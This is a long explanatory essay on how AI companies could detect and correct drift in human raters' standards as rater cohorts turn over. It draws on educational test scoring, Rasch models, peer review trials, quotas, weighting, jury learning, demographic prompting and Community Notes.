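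### Are the old verdicts worth matching?

A stored verdict can hide disagreement among the raters who produced it. In Chen and Zhang's toxicity task, if half of the earlier group had rated a post 1 and the other half 5, the correct answer would have been 3, which nobody chose. A new rater who gave it a 5 would have been marked wrong despite agreeing with half of the earlier group. Storing the individual ratings would let new raters see which precedents had wide support and which had split earlier raters almost evenly.

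In the Reddit task, the researchers counted a participant's decision as an error whenever it differed from the moderators' decision. But the participants were members of those communities, and some may have understood the moderators' standard and disagreed with it. Binding precedents would make the final verdicts more consistent, but they would also hide that disagreement from the company.

A collection of cases can be updated when the norm changes. To test a change of policy, Lu and colleagues relabeled 10,000 of their 50,000 posts and left the models unchanged. The system's average precision (the share of its labels that were right) fell only from 84.6 to 82.9 percent. Changing a norm this way is quick for the software, but rejudging the cases takes people longer. If the affected posts were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 stored cases needed new labels.

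None of these studies followed a pool of raters as some left and others replaced them, and it seems no other published study has. Chen and Zhang's toxicity task comes closest, because new participants from Prolific tried to reproduce earlier ratings by workers on Mechanical Turk. Binding cases brought the new participants 17 to 19 points closer to the earlier ratings than written rules did.

That is encouraging, but the researchers chose newcomers whose experience of toxic posts matched the earlier group's, and they did not bring in a third group to test whether the standard would last through another replacement. A company could test this by randomly giving half of each new cohort the stored cases and the other half only the rules, then comparing how much each half's judgments differed from those of the raters who had left.

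## Which checks detect and correct differences between old and new raters?

To compare new raters with those who have left, a company needs both groups' judgments of the same answers. Testing agencies have long collected such judgments because they hire temporary scorers to mark students' essays and explanations. When marks fall, an agency has to work out whether the students did worse or the new scorers were harsher.

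The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American schoolchildren. In 2022, 128 scorers marked over two million written answers in mathematics, according to NCES, the government statistics agency that runs the test. NAEP had 152 reading scorers in 2017 and 327 in 2019, so at least half of the 2019 group had not scored reading in 2017.

### Rescoring old answers

NAEP repeats some questions from one assessment to the next and keeps a sample of the old answers with their scores. NCES's *NAEP Item Scoring Process* describes how new scorers are checked against these old scores, a procedure called trend scoring. New scorers learn the same scoring guide as their predecessors, with notes on how earlier scorers handled unusual answers. For the harder questions, they must match experts' scores on at least 70 percent of a test set. They then score a set of old answers,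 and they can't start on the current year's answers until their scores are close enough to the old ones. They score more old answers throughout the work and must keep meeting the standard to continue.

The same procedure could work for chatbot answers. Suppose a company keeps 200 answers as anchor items, and its spring raters passed 120 of them. The autumn raters pass 100, because they mark as violations 30 that the spring raters passed and pass 10 that the spring raters marked as violations. If a pass counts as 1 and a violation as 0, the average difference between the verdicts (new minus old) is −20/200, or −0.10.

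To judge whether such a difference could be chance, NAEP uses the formula in NCES's *t statistics*:

t = D̄ / (s / √N)

Here D̄ is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and N is the number of answers. In the example, s is about 0.44, so t is about −3.2. NAEP accepts values from −1.5 to 1.5. If t is outside that range, the scorers stop until their trainer and supervisor have a plan, usually to discuss answers with the scorers or retrain them.

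NAEP also checks how often the new scores exactly match the old ones. The table shows how the autumn raters fare against NAEP's limits for two- and three-point questions, which come from NCES's *Reliability Statistics for Items Rescored for Current-Year Rater Consistency*. It assumes that the spring raters agreed with each other 86 percent of the time.

| Check | NAEP's limit | Autumn raters |
|---|---|---|
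| Exact agreement with old scores | Within 8 percent of the earlier scorers' agreement with each other | 80%, compared with 86% (pass) |
| Cohen's kappa | Above 0.7 | 0.6 (fail) |
| t statistic | −1.5 to 1.5 | −3.2 (fail) |

For questions with four to six points, the limits are 10 percent for agreement and 0.6 for kappa. A company would need both kinds of check, because t would be zero if the two cohorts condemned the same number of answers but chose different ones.

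NAEP uses the same limit for t regardless of how many answers the scorers have rescored. With 40 anchor items and the same proportions, t would be −1.4, and the company would miss a 10-point change in the pass rate. With 5,000 items, a one-point change could stop work. NCES estimates that in large samples about 15 percent of acceptable differences fail the test, so a company that checked 20 topics this way should expect about three false alarms. That is tolerable if an alarm leads to a discussion, but it would be much worse if raters lost their jobs over it.

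The choice of which old answers to rescore also affects the comparison. If a company rescored only answers that the spring raters had condemned, the autumn raters could disagree only by being more lenient, and they would almost certainly look lenient. In *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, Donoghue, McClellan and Hess warn that the usual calculations for rescored papers assume the wrong sampling model.

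Trained scorers can match their predecessors closely. In TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, scorers in 2019 gave old fourth-grade mathematics answers the same score they had originally received 97 percent of the time, averaged across countries. Scorers working in the same year agreed with each other 98 percent of the time. The gap was wider for the question with the lowest agreement in each country, where agreement averaged 87 percent across years and 92 percent within a year.

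Judging whether a ten-year-old has solved a sum is much easier than judging flattery, though. NCES accepts 60 percent exact agreement for complex writing scored on a six-point scale, which is probably a better guide to the agreement a company could expect among raters of chatbot replies.

### Harsher raters or worse answers?

Once a company knows that its new raters are harsher, it can estimate how much of a change in the ordinary ratings is due to them. A common tool for this is the many-facet Rasch model, which extends a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. For a verdict of pass or fail, it assumes that

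ln(P(pass) / P(fail)) = quality − difficulty − severity

Quality belongs to the answer, difficulty to the task and severity to the rater. All three are in logits, the units of the logarithm on the left. If an answer has a quality of 2, the task a difficulty of 0.5 and the rater a severity of 0.5, the total is 1, and the rater passes the answer about 73 percent of the time. A rater with a severity of 1.5 would pass it half the time. (For scores with more than two levels, the left side compares each score with the one below, and the right side also subtracts a number for that step.)

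The model can't compare cohorts that share no answers or raters. Suppose the spring raters judge only spring answers and the autumn raters only autumn answers. Adding 1 to the severity of every autumn rater and 1 to the quality of every autumn answer leaves all the predictions unchanged, so more data of this kind can't distinguish strict autumn raters judging good answers from lenient ones judging bad answers. If both cohorts judge some of the same answers, the model can estimate the difference in severity, because the quality of those answers is the same for both. Raters who work in both periods can also make the comparison possible, but only if their severity hasn't changed.

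Suppose the spring raters pass 80 percent of the chatbot's new answers in spring, and the autumn raters pass 65 percent in autumn. On the anchor items, the spring raters passed 60 percent and the autumn raters passed 50 percent, so the odds of a pass fell from 1.5 to 1. The autumn raters are therefore more severe by ln(1.5), or about 0.4 logits. We can estimate how the spring raters would have judged the autumn answers by multiplying the odds of a pass by 1.5. The odds rise from 65/35, or 1.86, to 2.79, which is a pass rate of about 74 percent.

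About 6 points of the 15-point fall come from worse answers and 9 from harsher raters. The table shows how this conclusion depends on the anchor items.

| Autumn raters' pass rate on anchor items (spring: 60%) | Estimated pass rate of autumn answers by the spring standard (spring answers: 80%) | Reason for the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | Worse answers |
| 50% | 74% | Both |
| 41% | 80% | Harsher raters |

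This calculation is approximate because it applies the model to averages, although answers differ in quality. A full analysis estimates each answer and each rater separately. It also needs enough anchor items, because a small error in the anchor pass rate changes how much of the fall the company attributes to its chatbot.

Severity matters less when raters compare two replies, because a harsh rater marks both down and the severity cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. A cohort can still change which reply it prefers, so a company that collects comparisons needs pairs of replies as anchor items. It should look for changes in what the raters favour, such as bluntness or length.

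### When anchor items mislead

Anchor items work only if raters judge them like any other answer. Suppose the autumn raters would pass only 41 percent of the anchor items because they are harsher, and their harshness accounts for the whole fall in the ordinary ratings. If they recognize half of the items and repeat the known verdicts, their pass rate will be about 50 percent, and the company will conclude that the chatbot has got somewhat worse. If they recognize all of them, the rate will be 60 percent, and the company will attribute the whole fall to the chatbot and might retrain it to fix a fault it doesn't have.

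Raters might recognize anchor items from training, from colleagues, or by an older model's style. A company can make this less likely by mixing the items into ordinary work and retiring them after a while, though each retirement leaves fewer items that link the newest raters to the earliest ones.

Anchor items also mislead if the norm has changed. Suppose the spring raters condemned 30 of the 200 items for giving lethal drug doses, and the company then allowed such answers in clinical settings, which covers all 30. The autumn raters correctly pass these items but condemn 30 others that the spring raters passed. Both cohorts pass 120 of the 200, so their overall severity looks the same. Without the 30 items about doses, the spring raters passed 120 of 170 (71 percent) and the autumn raters 90 (53 percent).

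Testing agencies mostly avoid this problem by keeping the norm fixed. Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues (2024) explain in *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* that the scoring guide for a repeated question must stay the same. When an agency does change something important, it may give up the comparison with earlier years. NCES has no cross-year reliability figures for the arts in 2008, because scoring procedures had changed, or for writing in 2011, when students first took the test on computers. After Jordan moved to computers for PISA 2022, another international test, most of the repeated questions in reading and science no longer fitted the old scale. According to the OECD, reviewers recommended comparing only Jordan's mathematics results with earlier years.

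AI companies revise their norms far more often, so they can't keep a guide unchanged for as long as a question is in use. But they could do something like what PISA did for Jordan and drop the comparison only for the topics that a revision affects.

A single figure for severity also hides pattern noise, since a cohort may be strict only about some topics. TIMSS has a similar problem when a question is unusually hard in one country. *Reviewing the TIMSS Achievement Data* (Tyack, Fishbein and colleagues, 2025) describes flagging a question for review if its difficulty in a country differs from the international average by more than 2 logits. A company could compare cohorts topic by topic in the same way, but it would want a tighter limit, because if one cohort passed half of the answers on a topic, another could pass anywhere from 12 to 88 percent without exceeding the 2-logit limit.

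### Second reviews at two public agencies

Rescoring old answers can show that raters differ, but someone then has to reduce the differences. Two studies of American public agencies suggest that having a second person review a decision can help a lot or hardly at all.

*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a randomized trial among food-safety inspectors in King County, which includes Seattle. The county assigned half of its inspection staff to peer review. For 16 weeks, those inspectors spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns conducting inspections, and each scored the health-code violations independently.

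Peer review led inspectors to detect and score 17 to 19 percent more violations, based on more than 28,000 inspections that staff in both groups conducted alone. It also appeared to make inspectors more alike. The increase came mainly from inspectors who had rarely cited violations, according to Stanford Lawyer. King County then made peer review standard practice.

The increase in citations doesn't necessarily mean that inspections became more accurate. The lenient inspectors may have learned to notice hazards they used to miss, or they may have become less willing to overlook trivial faults. Either way, the department's average standard became stricter. An AI company that paired its raters this way might get more consistent judgments but also a harsher chatbot, without anyone having decided to change the norm.

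The other study, *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019), covers the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over benefits for US veterans. For nearly 15 years, the board randomly selected 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft opinions for review by full-time attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the draft before issuing it. The study analysed almost 600,000 cases and found that the programme had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. The estimates were precise, so a small sample doesn't explain the result.

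| | Food inspectors | Veterans' appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A randomly chosen colleague | A full-time review attorney |
| What the reviewer did | Scored the same premises independently | Checked a draft that a judge had already written |
| What chance decided | Which inspectors took part | Which drafts the attorneys reviewed |
| Result | More violations cited, less variation between inspectors | No appreciable change in appeals or reversals |

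Ho and colleagues attribute the board's failure mainly to its incentives. The review programme was supposed to correct errors, but it also produced the board's accuracy rate, so the board would look less accurate if the attorneys counted more errors. The board advertised an accuracy rate of 94 percent. David Ames, who co-wrote the study and once headed the review office, called this "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems" in Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* (2019). Ho and Marcus, in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, add that the programme gave the board no incentive to improve.

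Differences other than incentives may also help explain the results. The inspectors reached verdicts independently before comparing them, whereas the attorneys started from a finished opinion and may have given it the benefit of the doubt. Inspectors also watched each other work for a whole day and could discuss what they had seen, while a judge got a memo only if the attorney found an error. Neither study varied these features separately, so we can't tell how much each mattered.

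The two studies also measured different things. Ho and colleagues looked at what happened to the board's decisions on appeal, while nobody checked the inspectors' work against a comparable outside authority. If a judge learned something from a memo, that judge's later drafts would improve whether or not the attorneys reviewed them, so comparing reviewed and unreviewed drafts would not show the learning. The trial among inspectors could show it because it followed the people who took part.

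The board kept a similar system. A later audit by GAO, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the board still checked a random sample of drafts each month but had not fully assessed the causes of common errors.

If a company has senior raters approve or reject new raters' work, its method is closer to the board's than to King County's. It could instead have an experienced rater and a new one judge the same answers separately, then discuss where they differed. NAEP uses both kinds of review. A second scorer rescores 5 to 25 percent of the answers, and supervisors review about 5 percent of each scorer's work while seeing the scores. With any method, a company should avoid judging its review team by how few errors the team finds.

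### What AI companies do

AI companies and their suppliers use some of the same tools. OpenAI used a screening test for InstructGPT's raters, and the contracts Lambert describes include calibration weeks. Careerflow's *How Human Preferences Shape AI Behavior* recommends mixing comparisons with known answers into regular batches and watching for "calibration drift". Careerflow sells such services, so its page is better evidence of what suppliers advertise than of what they do.

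None of this amounts to trend scoring unless a new cohort rejudges answers from an old one and the company compares the results. No AI developer seems to have published such a comparison. Test questions with known answers are a similar check, but companies commonly use them to catch careless individuals, and those questions tend to be easy. Borderline answers are more useful for detecting drift, because even cohorts with quite different standards will agree about the obvious ones.

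A company that wanted to look for drift in its old data might not have recorded enough to do so. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), available datasets often include the time of each judgment but do not reliably identify the rater. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) urges developers to build diagnostic checks into their preference data before, or at least while, they improve the algorithms that learn from it. Recording an anonymous code for each rater and repeating some items would be a cheap way to start.

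AI could also help link the cohorts. TIMSS already uses neural networks trained on experts' scores to check how consistent its human scorers are, including over time. A company could store one AI grader and have it score the answers that each cohort rates, as a rater whose severity never changes. This would also avoid the problem of human raters recognizing anchor items. But a new chatbot may write in a way that the old grader consistently over- or underrates, and the company would mistake the grader's error for a change in its raters.

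### Could stress change what raters prefer?

Anchor items compare new raters with old ones, but the old raters' judgments may have depended on their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters under sustained strain may start to prefer replies that comfort the user immediately and delay advice. They propose a method for auditing preference data for this effect but report no data from raters. The evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see a lot of violent and abusive material.

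Averaging might not remove such an effect. Suppose raters make 20 percent of their comparisons under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. Overall, they then choose it 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points, more often. If raters were otherwise evenly split, this would raise the comforting reply's score by 0.12 relative to the alternative. With a penalty weight of 0.1 for moving away from the starting model, an ideally trained chatbot would go from using the comforting reply half the time to using it 77 percent of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

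Collecting more ratings would not remove the shift. Agreement between raters would not reveal it if they all worked under the same conditions, and neither would testing the reward model on other judgments from the same people. Shared conditions also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgments within a group correlate at 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters.

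The audit would check whether a rater's preferences change as a session goes on or after a run of distressing conversations. It would also check whether raters' preferences change together, for example when the amount of sensitive material suddenly rises. The hypothesis would be weaker if these changes disappeared after accounting for topic, chatbot version and rating guidelines.

Most of that requires data that only companies have, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also plan a pilot with public models. It would measure how quickly and how strongly three versions of the open model Tulu 3 comfort users across 200 prompts. They acknowledge that the pilot can't show whether raters' stress caused any difference. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, supplied preference ratings for one stage of Tulu 3's training, so the pilot is at most a test of whether a comforting style can pass from one model to another.

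If the hypothesis is right, an ordinary anchor check could lead a company to correct the wrong raters. Suppose an exhausted cohort leaves and its rested replacements prefer less comforting replies. The check would show a difference, and the company might retrain the newcomers to match a standard that came from exhaustion. To test the hypothesis, the company could have the same raters judge similar pairs of replies at the start of a shift and after different kinds of work, randomly assigning who gets the distressing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest controlled studies like this but say the studies would need ethical review because they could retraumatize the raters.

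## Can the mix of raters be fixed in advance or corrected afterwards?

When a check shows that new raters are stricter than the old ones, a company can retrain them. It could also try to prevent the difference by controlling who joins the pool, or correct for it later by changing how much each person's ratings count. These methods can keep the pool's composition or average opinion steady, but that doesn't always keep the norm steady.

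### Quotas

A quota reserves places for each kind of rater, so that a similar person replaces anyone who leaves. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes a project that sought 120 American raters to judge chatbot safety, split equally among 12 groups formed from three age bands and four ethnic groups, which meant 40 people in each age band. After the researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, the youngest band had 49 people and the others had 27 or 28 each. The removals can't fully explain the imbalance, because the youngest band was still above its target after them.

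The four ethnic groups differ greatly in size in the United States, so equal quotas give the smaller ones more influence than a random sample would. That may be sensible, but whoever sets the quotas decides for everyone else how much influence each group gets.

Quotas become harder to fill as pools shrink. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several countries and languages, reports that every group of raters was half women and half men, but one of its Korean pools had nine people, which can't be split evenly. Replacing one person in that pool would change 11 percent of it.

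Balancing the pool on more traits also makes it harder to represent every combination of them. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalaycı and Micha, 2026) points out that six traits with three values each produce over 700 combinations, far more than a typical panel has seats. A company that sets a separate quota for each trait could meet its quotas for doctors and for Germans without having any German doctors.

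Even a perfectly filled quota fixes only the traits it lists, and people who share those traits often disagree.

### A third each year, or everyone every third year

Suppose a policy panel has nine members who each serve three years. The company can replace three of them every year or all nine every third year, and it needs the same number of new people either way. Suppose also, as before, that members' severity has a standard deviation of 15 points on a 100-point scale and that newcomers come from the same population. Replacing three members typically changes the panel's average severity by 15 × √6 / 9, or about 4.1 points. Replacing all nine typically changes it by 15 × √(2/9), or about 7.1 points.

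| | Replace three each year | Replace all nine every third year |
|---|---|---|
| Members with at least a year's experience as each year starts | 6, 6, 6 | 0, 9, 9 |
| Typical change in average severity as each year starts | 4.1, 4.1, 4.1 points | 7.1, 0, 0 points |
| Typical change over three years | 7.1 points | 7.1 points |

Staggered terms spread the change over smaller steps but don't reduce the total, and small steps may be harder to notice than one large jump. However, a staggered panel always has six experienced members who can judge the same new cases as the newcomers, so the company can compare the two groups directly.

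Staggering helps more if experienced members influence new ones. Suppose newcomers now come from a population that is 12 points stricter. If members don't influence each other, the panel becomes 4 points stricter each year and reaches 12 after three years. If each newcomer moves halfway towards the average of the sitting members on arrival, the panel is only 2 points stricter after one year, 4.5 after two and 7.6 after three, though it still eventually approaches 12. So staggered terms can delay a change of norm but don't prevent it. The delay gives the company time to decide whether it wants the change.

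Kalaycı and Micha study rotation for a different purpose, which is to give small groups a turn on permanent citizens' assemblies. In these assemblies, such as the one that the German-speaking community of Belgium set up in 2019, randomly chosen members are periodically replaced. If four groups make up one half, one quarter, one eighth and one eighth of a population, a panel of four can give two seats to the largest group and one to the next. The last seat can then alternate between the two smallest groups.

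This is fair over time, but it can make successive panels inconsistent by design. Suppose the largest group and one of the smallest would allow a reply, and the other two groups would condemn it. One panel would allow it by three votes to one, and the next would be tied. The scheme also loses the continuity of staggered terms, because nobody serves on two panels.

A company could also require every panel to include people from both sides of a known divide. Judges on mixed panels seem to moderate each other, but raters who work alone would not, so the rule would mainly help the smaller side. Suppose 40 percent of a large pool is strict and 60 percent is lenient. Strict raters will have a majority on about 35 percent of randomly drawn panels of three. If the company redraws every panel that is all strict or all lenient, that figure rises to 40 percent, because most of the discarded panels were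 entirely lenient.

### Giving some ratings more weight

If the mix has already changed, a company can borrow a correction from survey research. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, give each rater the weight

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the pool

Suppose half of the target population are parents. Parents condemn a certain reply 70 percent of the time and other people 40 percent, so the population's rate is 55 percent. A pool of ten parents and ten others has the same mix. If five parents leave, parents make up a third of the pool, and restoring the mix requires a weight of 1.5 for each parent and 0.75 for everyone else. Since the ratio is 2 to 1, the company can get the same effect by duplicating each parent's rating.

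| Who leaves | Unweighted rate | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 55% | 55% |
| Five typical parents | 50% | 55% |
| The five strictest parents | 43% | 45% |

In the last row, the five strictest parents, who left, condemned the reply 90 percent of the time, and the five who stayed condemned it 50 percent of the time. Weighting counts each remaining parent twice, but it can't recover the opinions of those who left. This could easily happen if the raters most upset by harmful material are also the first to quit.

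Weighting to correct for turnover also works badly when a group has few raters, because it can make the results more sensitive to the next departure. If a group makes up 30 percent of the population but supplies only 5 of 100 raters, each of the five gets a weight of 6. Replacing one of them with someone who disagrees would then change the overall rate by 6 points instead of 1. The 100 ratings also carry only about as much information as 43 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula for weighted samples.

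Eckman and colleagues tested their method on 3,000 tweets with simulated raters, half of them more likely than the other half to find a tweet offensive. When they trained models on an unbalanced pool, the models' probabilities matched the population's opinions less well. Copying the underrepresented group's ratings restored the match almost completely. The accuracy of the yes-or-no labels hardly changed in either case. The mix of raters can still matter, though, because near an even split a few points can change a chatbot's behaviour a lot.

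For hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, the correction did not help overall, though it did help on tweets that divided raters about evenly. The simulation also suited weighting, because raters differed systematically only by which of two groups they belonged to. In practice, companies have to guess which traits matter, then find trustworthy population figures for them. A census can supply these for a country, but probably not for the users of a particular chatbot.

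The company still has to choose the population, and correctly weighted ratings will then follow that population's average. If the public becomes more tolerant of insults, the weighted ratings will shift in the same direction. If all the new raters misread a guideline in the same way, no set of weights will correct the mistake.

### Keeping departed raters on a jury

Another approach is to predict what particular people would say, including people who no longer work for the company. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model on toxicity ratings from about 17,000 people, each of whom had rated at least 20 comments. A developer specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, such as six women and six men. The program then draws 100 juries that fit, averages the predicted ratings within each, and uses the median of those averages.

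Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of them. On average, these juries reversed 13.6 percent of a standard model's verdicts, and reversals were more common for comments that had divided the original raters. The moderators gave non-White people a share of jury seats 2.9 times their share of the original ratings. But the 13.6 percent figure may overstate the effect of choosing a jury, because the comparison also changed the model. Jury learning predicted the original raters' average more accurately than the standard model did, so it might have reversed some verdicts even with the original mix of raters.

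Knowing who the rater was improved the method's predictions more than knowing the rater's demographic traits. On a scale from 0 to 4, the standard model's predictions of a person's rating were wrong by 0.90 on average. Adding demographic traits reduced the error to 0.81, and adding the person's identity reduced it to 0.61. This is another reason to doubt that a company can replace a rater with someone who merely has the same age, sex and politics.

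In principle, jury learning could keep predicting the judgments of a whole cohort after its members had left. But the model would have to guess what they would think of new kinds of cases, with none of them there to correct it. The developer also has great power over the result. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model, and recommend publishing the jury's composition so that others can object.

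*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor to jury learning that uses different specialized parts of a network for raters with different demographics. On the same toxicity data, it predicted ratings better than the paper's version of jury learning in every demographic group. On chatbot safety, where demographics explained little of the variation in ratings, a fine-tuned language model did better.

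Jury learning did much worse on the toxicity dataset than on the others, where it was often second-best. Only 40 percent of raters appeared in both the training and test data for toxicity, compared with 85 to 92 percent for the other datasets. The datasets differ in other ways, but this may mean that jury learning works less well for raters who weren't in its training data, which would be a serious weakness when new raters arrive.

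The views of unusual raters are also hard to preserve. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, found that perspectivist models do better on people who tend to agree with others, and found no significant gain for people who had given more ratings. The choice of answers a rater judges may matter more than the number. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) mentions earlier work in which a few ratings of highly controversial texts improved considerably on a general model. A company could therefore ask raters to judge a small set of contested answers before they leave.

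*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes each rater's safety judgments as rules that people can read. The method first detects which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, are present in a text. It then fits a simple model for each rater, which treats a text as safe unless certain concepts or combinations of them appear. These models matched AI graders' labels more than 80 percent of the time. A company might be able to compare a newcomer's rules with a departed rater's to see whether the newcomer has misunderstood the task, reads a vague instruction differently or has different values. Oesterling and colleagues concede that the last two are often hard to tell apart.

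A readable rule is closer to a norm than a predicted vote is, because the company can decide whether to keep the rule. Using a rule also requires less trust in the choice of jurors.

### Asking a model to imitate a group

It would be much cheaper to tell a language model that it is, say, a Black woman with a college degree and ask for her ratings. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 open models on offensiveness, politeness and intimacy, comparing both the average and the full spread of the models' ratings with those of real people from each group.

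Without any profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Adding a profile often moved the ratings further from those of the people it described. Among models trained to follow instructions, this happened on average for Black and Asian people and for women. The shift was largest for ratings of offensiveness. For Black raters, it was equivalent to moving about 30 percent of the model's answers one more step away on the five-point scale.

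The table shows how far each group's average offensiveness rating was from the overall average, and how far the profile moved the models' ratings. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real difference from the average | Change caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

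Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone else's, but the models rated texts as more offensive when told to answer as a woman. They also exaggerated a real difference in Black raters' ratings. Models without instruction training did not have this problem, and their ratings generally moved closer to every group's. For politeness, profiles did no harm to the minority groups, partly because the models had underrated politeness without them and the profiles happened to raise the ratings.

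More detailed profiles don't solve the problem. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the available traits on five tasks with five models. Agreement with real raters was usually highest with one to three traits and fell when the profile included all of them. Part of this may be luck, because the paper compares the best result for each number of traits, and there are many possible pairs and triples but only one complete profile. But some losses are large. On politeness, adding race reduced weighted kappa from 0.349 to 0.252 for a Llama model and from 0.244 to 0.101 for a DeepSeek model.

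Profiles did sometimes help. For toxicity, for example, a profile combining sexual and gender identity with politics raised a Mistral model's kappa from 0.276 to 0.323. But a company would have to check each combination against real people, which removes much of the saving.

Training a model on real answers seems more promising than describing a group to it. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on American opinion surveys. On questions the model had not seen, training reduced the average distance between its answers and the public's from 0.22 to 0.13. But results on other topics depended on how closely those topics were related to the training data, and a model trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability.

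When a company simulates raters, it chooses their profiles, but their opinions come from the model. If the company replaces the model, the simulated group's opinions may change even though no real person has changed their mind.

### Rewarding agreement across a divide

Community Notes, on the social network X, avoids choosing a target mix. Users attach explanatory notes to misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and X publishes those that people with opposed views find helpful. *Birdwatch* (2022) introduced the method, which predicts each rating as

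rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, iᵤ is the rater's leniency and iₙ is the note's helpfulness. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a single axis, so their product is positive when both lean the same way. The program estimates all of these from past ratings. X's main rule publishes a note if iₙ is at least 0.40, fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and some further conditions are met.

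Suppose two camps have positions of +1 and −1, and μ plus each rater's leniency is 0.2. One camp gives a divisive note 1 and the other gives it 0. The formula fits these ratings if iₙ is 0.3 and fₙ is 0.5. Another note averages 0.8 in each camp, so its iₙ is 0.6 and its fₙ is 0.

| Mix of the two camps | Divisive note: average rating, iₙ | Broadly liked note: average rating, iₙ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.90, 0.3 | 0.80, 0.6 |
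| 50% and 50% | 0.50, 0.3 | 0.80, 0.6 |

If the mix changes, the divisive note's average falls sharply, but its helpfulness score stays the same. A stable score is useful when the pool has high turnover. The score is less stable in the real system, which penalizes large values of iₙ much more than large values of fₙ, so the score also depends on the number of ratings.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty has the same effect as about nine extra ratings from people who found the note no help at all. If people rate a note 0.5 higher than their leniency and position would predict, it needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. X publishes only about 9 percent of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. In Laprevotte's reconstruction, a third of the unpublished notes that met the other main conditions were good enough but had too few ratings. A supportive rating can even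 make a note lose its published status if it is only slightly more favourable than the model predicted.

Raters can also manipulate the method. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5 to 20 percent of raters could suppress helpful notes, and research showing that accounts can fake agreement between the camps. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) describes safeguards that X has added, including a search for groups that rate together and a waiting period to collect more ratings.

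Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X published earlier, and when it passes some further checks. In a test on 857,256 notes, this added 35,945 to the ones X had published. Randomly sampled users called the added notes helpful 85.8 percent of the time, compared with 90.8 percent for X's own. The method made it harder for attackers to suppress notes but easier to promote them. With five established accounts, an attacker could promote 17.7 percent of the targeted notes, up from 4.0 percent.

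These precedents concern only the strength of support for a note, so a new rater could not learn from them what counts as misleading. In the test, the program gave no weight to people who had not rated anything before a cut-off date, because it had no earlier ratings to place them in a camp. A company that hires raters on six-week contracts would have to wait until newcomers had judged enough answers to be placed, or give them a starting set to judge.

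X doesn't set how many conservatives or liberals a note needs, but it does choose to use only one axis of disagreement, "to avoid overfitting", according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). Raters of chatbot answers might divide over politics on one question and over medical caution on another, and a system that recognized only the political divide would miss the medical one. The score also depends on raters' current opinions, so if both camps became more tolerant of exaggeration, notes that exaggerate would start to pass.

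X can leave most notes unpublished because a post without a note stays as it was, but a chatbot usually has to give some answer, even if it is a refusal. A company could use agreement across camps to find norms that most of its raters accept, but it would need another way to decide the questions they still disagree on.
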